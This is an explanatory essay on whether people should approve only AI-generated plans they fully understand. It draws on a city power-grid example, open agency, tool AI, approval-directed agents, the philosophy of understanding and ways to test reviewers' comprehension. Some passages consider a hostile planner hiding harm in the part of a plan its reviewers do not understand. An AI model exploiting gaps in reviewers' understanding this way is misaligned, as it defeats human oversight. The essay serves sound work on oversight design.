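# Restricting AI systems to plans humans can fully understand, and what that costs in capability

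## What does it mean to approve only plans that people understand?

The comprehension requirement is a proposed rule for using AI systems that plan better than people do. It allows a plan to go ahead only if the people who must approve it understand it. They must reject a plan they cannot understand, even if it is better than the alternatives.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to redesign its power grid so that storms cause fewer blackouts. The system returns a map of new lines and battery sites, along with a table of several thousand settings for protective relays, the devices that cut off a section of the grid when something fails. The city's engineers understand the map, because two substations carry too much load on hot days and the new equipment relieves them. The relay settings cut blackouts by a third in simulated storms, but no engineer can explain why they work better than the usual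 ones or predict what they would do in a kind of failure that the simulator leaves out.

A city that applies the requirement does not install the relay settings in the table. It may not be able to use the map of new lines either, because new lines change how current flows during a fault, and with the old relay settings they could leave the grid worse off than before. The engineers can ask for a different plan, spend longer studying this one, or leave the grid alone. The capability cost is the blackouts the city could have avoided, the delay, and the engineers' hours.

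In this example the AI system is the planner and the engineers are the reviewers. The plan is the whole proposed course of action, including what people and machines will do if things turn out differently than expected. A plan is opaque if its reviewers cannot say why it should work or what else it would do. Whether a plan is opaque therefore depends on who reviews it and how long they have. A relay specialist with a free month might understand a table that a general engineer could not understand by Friday. A plan can also be opaque simply because there is too much of it to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

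Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a plan, an answer or a line of reasoning. Roboticists use the word more narrowly. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) calls a robot's plan legible if an observer can tell what goal the robot is pursuing. The city's plan would easily pass that test, since everyone knows it is meant to prevent blackouts, but the relay table would still be opaque.

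A good plan can be hard to understand partly because of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. If the score depends on how few simulated blackouts occur, a setting that engineers understand earns the same reward as an equally effective one that nobody can explain. Developers can change the training so that a system learns only strategies its overseer understands, but the comprehension requirement in its plain form leaves training unchanged and applies when people decide whether to approve a plan.

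Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about an AI system's output can still satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no. Much of what passes for human oversight is, in Lumbroso's words, "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". Several coding assistants, for instance, ask users to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available. Lumbroso accepts a one-word approval if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

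It then matters how closely people can examine the reasons, and Lumbroso distinguishes three degrees. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system actually does. For example, the planner's report might state that one relay in the city's table trips early because the cable behind it overheats. That reason is legible. It is also contestable if the report adds that a thicker cable would call for a later trip, and verifiable if an engineer can enter a thicker cable and see whether the planner changes the setting.

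### Understanding the plan and understanding the planner

To approve only plans they understand, people need a chance to review each plan before it is carried out. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, builds this step into what he calls the open agency model, which he contrasts with the older picture of a single agent that both makes plans and acts on them. In an open agency, AI models draft several competing plans on request, and other models criticise the drafts and predict their results. Agents with fixed budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler gives people the job of choosing among the plans, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain them. One AI model may fill several of these roles, because the open agency model divides up the work without specifying which system does each part.

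Drexler argues that people need to be able to interpret the proposals but have much less need to interpret the process that produced them. Models drafting a plan may exchange messages that no person can read. Human engineers, he notes, already find ordinary language insufficient for design and rely on software and other tools. But a plan of action has to call for concrete actions by somebody, which guarantees a basic kind of interpretability.

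Engineers given a concrete instruction such as "Set this relay to trip after 0.3 seconds" know exactly what to do but have no idea why. To address this, Drexler proposes that evaluators favour plans with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny. Under his proposal a good explanation counts in a plan's favour, whereas the comprehension requirement makes it a condition of approval. The difference matters when the best-scoring plan is also the worst explained.

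Choosing among several plans is no substitute for understanding them. One critic of the open agency model calculated that picking the best of four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits of information about what the chooser wants, while a single serious proposal contains many thousands of bits. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore still comes from the planner.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has asked what could justify anyone's confidence in a very powerful system just before they switch it on. He sorts the possible answers into three grounds:

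- People have reviewed the system's output so well that its motives no longer matter.
- People understand the system's thinking well enough to know that it was never looking for anything harmful.
- The system has a long record of similar tasks, and its developers have fixed what went wrong along the way.

Under the comprehension requirement, people must review and understand the plan itself, however good the planner's record is. Even if forty other cities had installed this planner's relay tables without trouble, the engineers would still have to reject their own tables if they didn't understand them.

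People do not hold most experts to this standard. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts that people may depend on an AI system for things they cannot easily verify, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia. This holds only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to its reliability. That passage concerns information and advice, where a person can often get a second opinion. The case for a stricter standard is stronger when a plan is new, hard to reverse and unlike anything in the planner's record.

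Soares thinks that heavy reliance on reviewing output is doomed for the tasks that worry him most. One of his reasons, that people cannot judge any plan powerful enough to matter, is still disputed. His other reason is that a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". His example is a system that proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and then build whatever the results suggest. Reviewers can read every word of that proposal without learning what the system will build, because that depends on experiments nobody has run. If they approve it, they are trusting the system's later thinking, so they still need to understand the planner. A plan therefore has to include its contingencies before anyone can claim to understand it. If the planner cannot list them, reviewers can approve the work only as far as the next branch and then review it again. Drexler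 similarly recommends that people carry out plans in increments and review them as they go. This works better for a power grid than for anything that has to happen quickly.

People can understand a plan without understanding the planner, and vice versa. A driver can understand a route without knowing how the navigation software found it. Researchers could also, in principle, establish that a planner is honest and well-meaning even though nobody understands its relay table. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can help with both. It is evidence about how the model arrived at the plan, and it may contain the explanation that reviewers need. Only the explanation counts toward the comprehension requirement, and reviewers have to judge it as they would a colleague's argument.

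Some of Drexler's critics reply that a readable plan is never enough, and that people must also inspect the model's internal workings for signs of deception. How far they are right depends on how completely the reviewers understand the plan. If the engineers know everything of consequence that the relay table would do, the planner can't use it to carry out a hidden motive. But if they understand only nine tenths of it, the planner's motives matter a great deal, because a hostile planner would put the harm in the part they don't understand.

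In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher davidad proposes that people understand the world-model, rather than the plan or the planner, as fully as they understand existing science. The world-model is the description of how the world works that the planner uses to make plans. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy, software proves bounds on how the policy performs in that model, and stakeholders read reports before deciding whether to deploy it. In the city's case, the engineers would need to understand the simulator fully but would rely on the proof for the relay table. davidad now describes the draft as largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

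### Tool AI and approval-directed agents

The idea of having a person decide whether to act on an AI's plan goes back at least to 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that a powerful AI would be an agent. He proposed a "tool" instead and gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

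He described the two designs as short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can have the system summarise the calculation instead of executing the action.

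Karnofsky assumed that the summary would be easy to understand, as it is for a road route. But a summary of the relay table that an engineer could take in over an afternoon might have to leave out whatever makes the table work. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an oracle being a system that only answers questions. The new name emphasizes the planning, and a plan can do harm whoever carries it out. Karnofsky also expected people to relax the review with experience. In data collection, he suggested, developers could let the system skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. The strict comprehension requirement does not allow trust based on such a record.

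Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed building the reviewer's judgement into the system. In his thought experiment, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a person named Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. He acknowledged that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able, because an action has to look good to both. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when it can see better ones.

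Approval-directed agents are a similar idea to the comprehension requirement, but they do not satisfy it. The human overseer need not see an action before the agent takes it, and may rate it highly because he has misunderstood it. To address this, Christiano proposed improving the overseer along with the agent, for instance by giving him several copies of the current AI as assistants. In a later interview, he described a case where this fails. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, thereby "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

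### How much understanding, and for which plans?

Under a strict version of the requirement, reviewers must understand every part of a plan that could affect its outcome. Hardly any large organisation works this way now. No single engineer understands a whole power grid, and modern projects rely on components that people use without examining how they work.

Graded versions require deeper understanding of some things than of others. The most fully specified is the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from an AI system. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. They need a thorough grasp of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis.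 They need to know no more than the rest of the industry about why a model behaves as it does, because so little is known about this. The group can pool its knowledge, as long as at least one of them understands each key aspect.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that requires such evidence for work to continue. The nearest legal rule they cite is article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capabilities and limitations. The act is vague about how much they must understand, and it applies to the system as a whole, whereas the comprehension requirement applies to each plan.

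A graded rule still needs a threshold for how much understanding is enough. Lumbroso, who knew neither the programming language nor the platform, had AI systems build an entire mobile app. Lumbroso could verify the reasons about the app's purpose, but could only read and contest those about the code. That seems sufficient for a small app, but for the relay table it would mean that the engineers know what the settings are for and take the rest on trust.

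That difference suggests that the required depth of understanding should depend on what could go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that people need not review every action by hand and that safeguards such as automated checks and limited permissions can direct their attention to decisions with greater potential impact. But somebody has to judge the stakes before anyone understands the plan, and the stakes of an opaque plan may be hidden too. Limits on what a plan can affect are a sounder basis for deciding how much people must understand than a guess at what it will do. If the city tries the relay table on one district that it can disconnect from the rest, the engineers know roughly the worst that can happen without understanding any of the settings. *Role Architectures* similarly recommends keeping the stakes of any one proposal low enough that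 people can survive an occasional serious mistake.

### Cost, enforcement and acceptance

Whichever version people choose, they need to know how much capability they would lose. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects to give up some capability so that people can keep control of AI models in language they understand. Suleyman called this "a very tough tradeoff" but did not estimate the loss. It could be trivial if the best plan that people understand is nearly as good as the best possible plan, and very large if it is not. Apart from any loss in plan quality, effective oversight can undermine the main selling point of AI agents, their ability to work alone, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

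The rule is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer can approve a plan just as easily without understanding it. The temptation to do so grows with the workload. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

Developers may be unwilling to accept such a rule if others do without it. In 2012, Karnofsky faced the objection that people would build agents to outrace other teams. Christiano regards competition as nearly the whole problem, because a developer that takes the time to understand its systems can fall behind one that does not.

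## When does a reviewer understand a plan?

Philosophers have offered several accounts of understanding, and a reviewer could satisfy one while failing another. Most of these accounts are about understanding nature or history, but they apply to plans with little change.

The city's storm plan is simpler than the relay table. When forecasters expect a severe storm, the grid's operators charge every battery site and then open six switches, which split the grid into five islands. Each island runs on its own batteries and solar panels, so a tree that falls on a line in one of them can't black out the other four. After the storm, the operators close each switch only once the alternating current on both sides is in step.

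### What philosophers mean by understanding

Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, distinguishes understanding from knowledge with an example in which a woman's knee bumps a table and spills her coffee. Someone who missed it can learn from a reliable witness that the bump caused the spill, and still have no idea whether a harder bump would have spilled the coffee too. Grimm argues that to understand why it spilled, a person must grasp how the parts of the situation depend on one another, which means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or won't change the rest. Similarly, an engineer who reads in the planner's report that splitting the grid prevents blackouts may know that it does, but she understands why only if she can also say what would happen if the grid were split into three islands instead of five, or if one switch were stuck shut.

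Jonathan Kvanvig holds that to understand a whole subject, such as politics, a person must see how the pieces of information about it fit together. He thinks a reader who learns about the Comanche from a book that is accurate only by accident can still come to understand Comanche history. Duncan Pritchard objects that made-up facts can't give anyone a real understanding of the world, even if they turn out to be accurate. A planner's explanation of its own plan could also be accurate only by accident. Even if Kvanvig is right, a city can't rely on such luck, because the engineers can't tell whether the explanation is accurate until they check it.

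A story can also be coherent but wrong. Grimm imagines a shaman in the coffee shop who believes he spilled the cup by willing it. This fits everything else he believes, and he can even say that the cup would have stayed upright if he hadn't willed it. Grimm calls this "subjective understanding" and reserves "objective understanding" for a grasp that is also more or less correct. The comprehension requirement has to mean the objective kind, especially since people often feel they understand things when they don't.

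Alison Hills describes understanding as a kind of control over an explanation. In her example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of why owing help makes giving right. A person with control can explain the link in her own words, draw conclusions from it and keep reasoning when the case changes. If the city closed one of its battery sites, an engineer who understood the storm plan in this way could work out how to change it without going back to the planner. Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, replies that people already use these abilities in ordinary knowledge, but a reviewer needs them however they are classified.

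Henk de Regt proposes that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". By this test, an engineer who understands the storm plan can predict straight away that an island full of air conditioners will run down its batteries first on a hot night. With the relay table, she would have to run the simulator to make any prediction. The test depends on the person's skills, and de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that what counts as intelligible can change over time, so a plan that is opaque today may become intelligible later. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, might also pass the test. A reviewer who can reason fluently with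 the planner's explanation therefore still has to check it against the grid.

Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a good explanation doesn't have to be entirely true. Her example is the ideal gas, a model that is strictly true of no gas but shows how real gases behave by leaving out details that don't matter to the inquiry. Other philosophers reply that the false parts of such a model are merely convenient and that only its true parts explain anything. Both sides can accept an engineer treating each island as a single battery feeding a single load when she wants to know how long the power will last, but she can't use that simplification to find out which relay will trip. Scientists who use the ideal gas also know what it leaves out, whereas engineers who read a planner's summary of its own plan may not know what the summary omits.

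### A ladder of understanding

These accounts can be combined into a ladder, on which a reviewer of the storm plan needs more understanding at each rung:

1. She can restate the plan. She can list the six switches and say when operators will open and close them. A good memory is enough for this, and she could do the same for the relay table.
2. She can say why each step is there. Operators charge the batteries first because an island can't draw power from outside. They wait for the currents to fall into step because joining two islands too early can send a damaging surge through the equipment.
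3. She can predict the plan's effects and side effects, including any that the planner didn't mention. Battery inverters, which turn a battery's direct current into alternating current, supply far less current to a short circuit than the main grid does. Relays that wait for a large surge may therefore miss a fallen line and leave it live in the street.
4. She can say what would make the plan fail and how operators would find out. The batteries will run flat if the storm lasts too long. If the storm also cuts the radio link to a switch, the control room may show the switch as open when it is still closed.

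An engineer can memorise the planner's reasons as easily as its steps. Knowing them shows understanding only if she can use them to work out something new, which is why Grimm and Hills emphasise changed cases. People don't always climb the rungs in order. An experienced line worker may correctly predict which district will lose power first without being able to say why, but this skill is least reliable when the plan is unlike any the worker has seen.

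Predicting side effects is especially hard because reviewers have to rule things out. Soares gives the extreme example of a plan in the form of an enormous string of bits. When people decode it, they find instructions for DNA that supposedly codes for a protein factory, which would help build tiny machines. Reviewers might find good evidence that the DNA codes for such a factory, but it would be much harder to confirm that it does nothing else.

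### Plans that branch

An engineer might fully understand the first steps of a plan and know very little about the later ones. Soares compared real plans to trees because they branch wherever the next step depends on what has happened so far. If operators could reset all six switches every hour, they would have 64 possible settings each time and about a billion billion possible sequences over a ten-hour storm.

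The lack of a fixed rule makes a plan harder to understand than the number of branches does. For example, operators might open a switch whenever a line beyond it has failed twice within an hour. Engineers can try this rule on awkward cases and learn how it behaves without listing every sequence. Reviewers of Soares's laboratory plan have no such rule, so approving all of it would mean trusting the system's later thinking and its idea of a good outcome.

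Reviewers can still understand parts of such a plan in advance, including its first steps, what they should learn from each experiment, and any limit that holds on every branch. For instance, the city could let the planner choose the switch settings during a storm but wire the hospital's supply so that no command can disconnect it. The engineers would then know that the planner's commands can't disconnect the hospital, whichever branch the planner takes.

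### Strategies that reviewers would not have found

A planner may also propose something that its reviewers had never considered. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and so can't predict sharply what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, but the novice can still be sure that it won't knock the board over. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise people, because they can play perfectly too.

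A system usually surprises people because it is more capable than they are. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it does. But Yudkowsky notes that a system that is less capable than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to think about. A program that only tunes relay settings could do this.

A plan can surprise reviewers in this way and still meet the comprehension requirement. Reviewers don't have to predict the plan, and a chess player can often see the point of a move she would never have found herself. Yudkowsky's "strong uncontainability" is a more serious problem. Here the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they can't recognise that its strategy is good even when they see it. He imagines showing the sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century. They could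 understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't know enough physics to see why the air conditioner should work.

However, Yudkowsky's medieval householders get no explanation or demonstration. Some of them might understand the machine after a month of lessons on how gases heat up under pressure and cool as they expand. Reviewers who can't understand a strategy when they receive it may therefore be able to understand it later, depending on how much they would have to learn first and how long the decision can wait.

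### Understanding shared by a team

No one person understands a whole airliner. The engineers who know its wings rely on others who know its engines or software, so a rule requiring one person to understand everything would ground every large aircraft. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit avoids this problem by letting a team pool its knowledge.

Understanding is harder to pool than facts. A colleague can pass on the time of a train by saying it, but Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued that expressing one's understanding doesn't normally give it to the listener. Hills thinks this is because understanding is a skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an easier case, in which someone arrives late, says "traffic", and the person waiting understands at once. This works because the listener already knows about traffic. A battery specialist can't do the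 same for a colleague who knows nothing about batteries, so much of a team's understanding stays divided among its members, who have to trust one another for the rest. A review of Elgin's *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to her the view that people who divide up the work of inquiry must be trustworthy for this reason.

Trust between specialists doesn't help with a danger that none of them can see. In the storm plan, the battery specialist knows that inverters supply little current to a short circuit, and the relay specialist knows that the relays cut the power only when they detect a large surge, but neither may realise that a fallen line could stay live. Five parts can interact in ten pairs, and fifty parts in 1,225, so a team needs people who understand the connections as well as the parts. Aircraft designers keep this manageable by agreeing in advance what each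 part must do for the others. Rewarding a planner only for preventing blackouts doesn't encourage it to keep the parts separate, so any setting in its relay table might depend on any other.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a similar question when they handed part of a proof to a computer. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than 1,000 hours of computer time, as Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* recounts. They supposed that some map needs five colours, and took the smallest such map. They then listed arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any such map, and showed that no map containing one of them could be the smallest. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of 1879 had four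 cases to check, while theirs had more than a thousand, far too many to work through by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what a proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017) set out his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable, meaning that a person could look it over and check it. The new proof met the first two conditions, but nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted that part because they trusted the machine, based on experience of how such machines behave. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now included experiments, with the errors that experiments are prone to.

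Among Tymoczko's critics, Paul Teller thought he had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a long argument remains the same kind of thing even if another person can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand also depends on experience, so computers had introduced nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

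These replies defend the proof's standing without showing that anyone understands why the theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and saw little real doubt about the result. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to produce a newer proof of it. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, presents a fully computer-checked version but still finds "a hint of defeat" in the 1976 triumph.

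Reviewers of plans can use a distinction that Secco and Pereira borrow from O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check every step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps prove the theorem. Mathematicians could see why Appel and Haken's list of cases would settle the question, even though they couldn't check each case themselves. Engineers can likewise leave the arithmetic of the storm plan to a computer if they know what it is calculating and why the answer matters.

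The relay table fails even this looser test. The engineers know that the settings did well in simulated storms, but those storms are only a sample, and nobody can explain why the settings should work in others. Appel and Haken's list, by contrast, covers every possible map. Their proof also only had to settle the question mathematicians asked, whereas using the relay settings will have effects that nobody asked about.

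### A working definition

Under the comprehension requirement, reviewers understand a plan if between them they can correctly explain why each important step is there, predict the plan's effects and side effects, and say what would make it fail. They must be able to do this for situations the planner has not discussed. They may leave calculation to computers on the terms just described. If later steps depend on events, reviewers must understand the rule for choosing those steps. If there is no such rule, they can approve the plan only as far as the next choice, or within limits that make every remaining choice acceptable.

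Which steps matter depends on the decision the reviewers have to make. Without a purpose, full understanding has no end point. An engineer could study a switch, then the copper in its contacts, then the atoms in the copper. A reviewer of Elgin's work asks of any claim that something is true enough, "true enough for what?", and the same question applies to understanding. People who have to approve or reject a plan understand it fully if nothing they have yet to learn about it would change their decision. The engineer can ignore the atoms, but she needs to know whether a surge could weld the contacts shut.

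Reviewers can never be certain that they understand a plan well enough, since they would have to know what they are missing. They can also judge their understanding against too narrow a purpose. A planner scored on the number of blackouts might accept fewer but longer ones, and someone who depends on a breathing machine at home may care far more about how long the power is off. An engineer who can predict only the number of blackouts does not understand the plan well enough to approve it on that person's behalf.

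## How can reviewers' understanding be tested?

Asking the city's engineers whether they understand the storm plan would be a poor test, because people overestimate their understanding of how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the two psychologists measured it. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated themselves lower after trying to explain. Across two of the studies, the drop was about half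 a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

People overrated their grasp of mechanisms far more than their knowledge of facts or film plots. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found no such illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta. An operator may therefore correctly judge that she knows how to run the storm plan, then wrongly conclude that she knows why it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse the two because "How does this work?" can mean either.

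Other researchers have since found the illusion in children, in experts and in people's views of government policy. When psychologists repeated a well-known study of policy explanations with about a thousand people, participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain the policies. Explaining did not make their politics less extreme, however, contrary to the original study's claim. Expertise may make the illusion worse, because graduates in one study overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field but not everyday topics. People also overrate their knowledge of a topic when they think others in their community understand it. This is a risk for any team that pools its knowledge, because an engineer may feel she understands the relays when only the relay specialist does.

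People rate their own understanding both times in these experiments, so the drop in ratings shows only that they changed their minds. Measuring how much they knew requires giving them a task.

### Explaining a plan back

People lower their ratings of their own understanding more after explaining a subject than after just thinking about it, so asking reviewers to explain a plan may correct their overconfidence as well as reveal it. Some doctors already do this with patients. In the teach-back method, a patient says in her own words what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong, and the surgeon corrects any mistakes. Asking "Do you understand?" is less reliable. According to *Enhancing informed consent through multimedia tools in pediatric spinal surgery*, patients may wrongly say yes because they overestimate their understanding, want to seem competent or don't like to admit confusion,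 and engineers reviewing a plan on a deadline have the same reasons to say yes.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed studies of what patients understand about the treatment they agree to, and found their comprehension limited. Teach-back seems to help. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022) reported better consent in a role-played discussion of gallbladder surgery. A review, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, cites evidence that interactive methods work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, but it also cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital residents routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

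Even a good score can be hard to interpret. Participants in *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a comprehension test, but nobody had established a minimum score for valid consent.

Teach-back also relies on a surgeon who knows enough to notice when the patient gets something wrong. When an AI system has written the plan, the person listening to a reviewer's explanation may understand the plan no better than the reviewer does, and so may miss mistakes.

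Mathematicians and computer scientists now have a version of this problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a new rule for 2027 that an author must explain each submitted paper on video. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them, and that the organisers don't want speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

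The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. If the authors send no video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. STOC's *Call for Papers* also limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI.

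STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. If the 99 programme committee members divided the videos, each would have about 17 to watch, a modest seven hours of work. But nobody can interrupt a recording, and an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. A fluent talk may show only that the speaker can restate the argument and its reasons, the two lowest rungs of the ladder of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit is more demanding because it rules out AI help. A live examiner could also ask what would happen if one of the assumptions failed.

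### Quizzes on AI-assisted code

Software offers a more direct comparison between producing something and understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. After at most 35 minutes of work, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested them on the library's concepts, on working out what pieces of code do, and on finding faults in them.

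The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Judged by finished code alone, the AI group would have seemed to understand more, because everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 others did not.

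Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Four developers had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Two others also had it write their code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves. Still, someone looking only at the code could hardly have told which group had written it.

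In self-reports, the group without AI correctly said they had learned more. But an average across 26 people can be in the right direction even when many individual answers are wrong, and the city has to decide about individual reviewers.

Later work also tests people without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce limits on AI use. It argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work with very different skills, and uses contests that ban AI to help tell them apart.

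Reviewers should therefore take their test without using the planner or running the simulator on the cases in the questions. They can still use a calculator.

### Predicting what happens when something changes

Examiners can also ask reviewers to predict what a plan would do in a new situation. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), proposed two tests of this kind for machine-learning models. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the resulting output and say what would have to change to produce a different output. To test forward simulation on the storm plan, examiners might ask whether the hospital's island would keep its power until dawn if one battery site failed at midnight. For a counterfactual test, they might describe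 an island that lost power at four in the morning and ask what would have prevented the outage.

Reviewers have to predict what the system will do, even if it does the wrong thing. If the relays wouldn't trip, an engineer who answers that they *should* has misunderstood the plan.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), tested what makes such predictions easier. They varied how many factors a model used and whether people could see its internal workings. People predicted its output best when it used few factors and its workings were visible. Reviewers can also inspect the relay table, but that doesn't help much because it has several thousand settings.

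Engineers may also get many answers right from general knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures what an explanation adds beyond this by collecting predictions first without the explanation and then with it. The city could make a similar comparison by also testing engineers who know the grid but haven't read the plan. If they score nearly as well as the reviewers, the questions are too easy to show that anyone understands the plan.

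### A 20-question test

Suppose the city writes 20 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a particular district would lose power under an altered version of the storm plan. In one version a switch sticks shut, and in another a battery site is missing. A reviewer passes if she gets at least 15 right. If she answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of passing is the sum, for *k* from 15 to 20, of C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right.

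For a guesser, *p* is one half, so all 1,048,576 patterns of right and wrong answers to the 20 questions are equally likely. Of these, 21,700 contain at least 15 right answers, so the guesser passes about 2% of the time. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time passes about 80% of the time. The table also shows a test of 100 questions with a pass mark of 75.

| How often the reviewer is right | Chance of passing with 15 of 20 | Chance of passing with 75 of 100 |
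|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

The short test is good at catching guessers but poor at separating a reviewer who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. An engineer who has never opened the plan might get 70% right from general knowledge, which would give them a 42% chance of passing. The test also needs a balance of "yes" and "no" answers, because if the right answer to 15 of the questions is "no", someone who believes the plan always works will pass.

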